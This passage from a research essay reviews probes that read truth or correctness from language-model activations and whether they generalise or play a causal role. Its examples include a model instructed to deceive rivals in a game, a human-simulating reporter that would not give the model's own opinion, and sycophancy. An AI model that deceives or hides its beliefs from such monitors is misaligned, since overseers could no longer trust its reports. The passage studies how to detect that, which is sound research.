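A second experiment shows that a probe can be perfect on checked cases and still fail on other cases. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, then fitted one probe under those instructions and another under a different version of them. Neither probe made a mistake on new conversations with allies under the first instructions. In the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the secret value, the successful probes may only be reading a stored copy of it.

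Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar ambiguity in ordinary questions. A model's judgement of its answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a probe trained on correctness may learn the judgement instead. In one of Lu's examples, a model gives 197 as the answer to 14 × 14 and then assigns an 86% probability to that answer being correct. Lu collected confident mistakes like this one, and correct answers that the model had confidently rejected, from questions about mathematics and films.

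A probe for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu trained probes on correctness in one subject and tested them on the other, using four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probes ranked the wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons. A direction based on the model's opinion transferred in every case, but one based on correctness, with opinion held constant, did not.

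Lu chose cases that the model had misjudged, so any internal signal that the judgement relied on was likely to point the wrong way. This partly explains the result, but the result still shows that successful transfer doesn't reveal which of two labels a probe has learned.

Lu measured a model's opinion by asking the model. A probe trained this way on the replies of a human-simulating reporter would also predict what a human would believe, rather than the model's own opinion, which an honest reporter would give.

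### Readouts that play no part in the answer

A probe that reads truth on both checked and unchecked answers may still tell us little about how the model arrived at them, because the model may not have used what the probe reads. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on 160 questions about familiar things. The probe also worked on questions about made-up things, scoring 0.844 and 0.913 on two test sets. Yet the model's own yes-or-no answers failed to express the direction that the probe could read.

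Researchers can test whether a model uses a probe's direction by removing it. If the direction w has length 1, they replace the activation h with h − (w·h)w, which leaves the probe nothing to read. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this to networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The probes had successfully read many properties of the puzzles, but removing their directions changed the networks' behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions did.

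Another way is to push the activations along the direction and see whether the answers change. Ying and colleagues separated general directions, which work in all their domains, from specific ones, which work in one domain and perform close to chance in the rest. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (changes of 0.05 and −0.07 in its logarithm).

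The direction that transferred best made the answers slightly worse, which is a problem for the view that transfer is a sign of a shared mechanism. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. They also suggest that the result may be due to the test, which used only factual questions. Those questions suit the factual directions, while the general direction also includes variation due to sycophancy. The effects were small, and they changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

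A failed intervention is not conclusive either. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false well across domains. Removing one would leave the other four, so a small effect would not prove that the model ignores the information. The effect of an intervention also depends on how researchers fit the probe. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between average activations affected their models' output far more than directions from logistic regression, even though researchers could use both to read the truth.

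Interventions that transfer between tasks are better evidence for a shared mechanism. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compares questions about beliefs, photographs and code that no longer match reality. Very similar sets of attention heads mattered in all three tasks. The researchers also applied steering directions from one task to another. On questions about photographs, the direction from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own direction, and the direction from code had 23%. On questions about code, the other two directions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code's own. Shuffling the directions among the heads had little effect. The tasks seem to share part of a mechanism, but how much varies a good deal from pair to pair.

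Nobody has done the same for correctness on answers that people cannot check, and even a positive result would not show that the model reached those answers in the same way as the checked ones. A model can reach answers by different routes and then assess them all in the same way. In the hemisphere network that adds the results of two paths, a probe for "yes" could read the total and would work equally well whether latitude or longitude settled the answer. It would also report "yes" for Sydney, because the total does not show which path produced it.

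A probe can be useful even without evidence of a shared mechanism. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method no more accurate than people or the model's own output is still worth having if it makes different mistakes. The probes of Mishra and colleagues clearly outperformed two common measures of a model's uncertainty, but in the two larger models they did about as well as asking the model whether the answer was right and reading the probability it gave to "yes".
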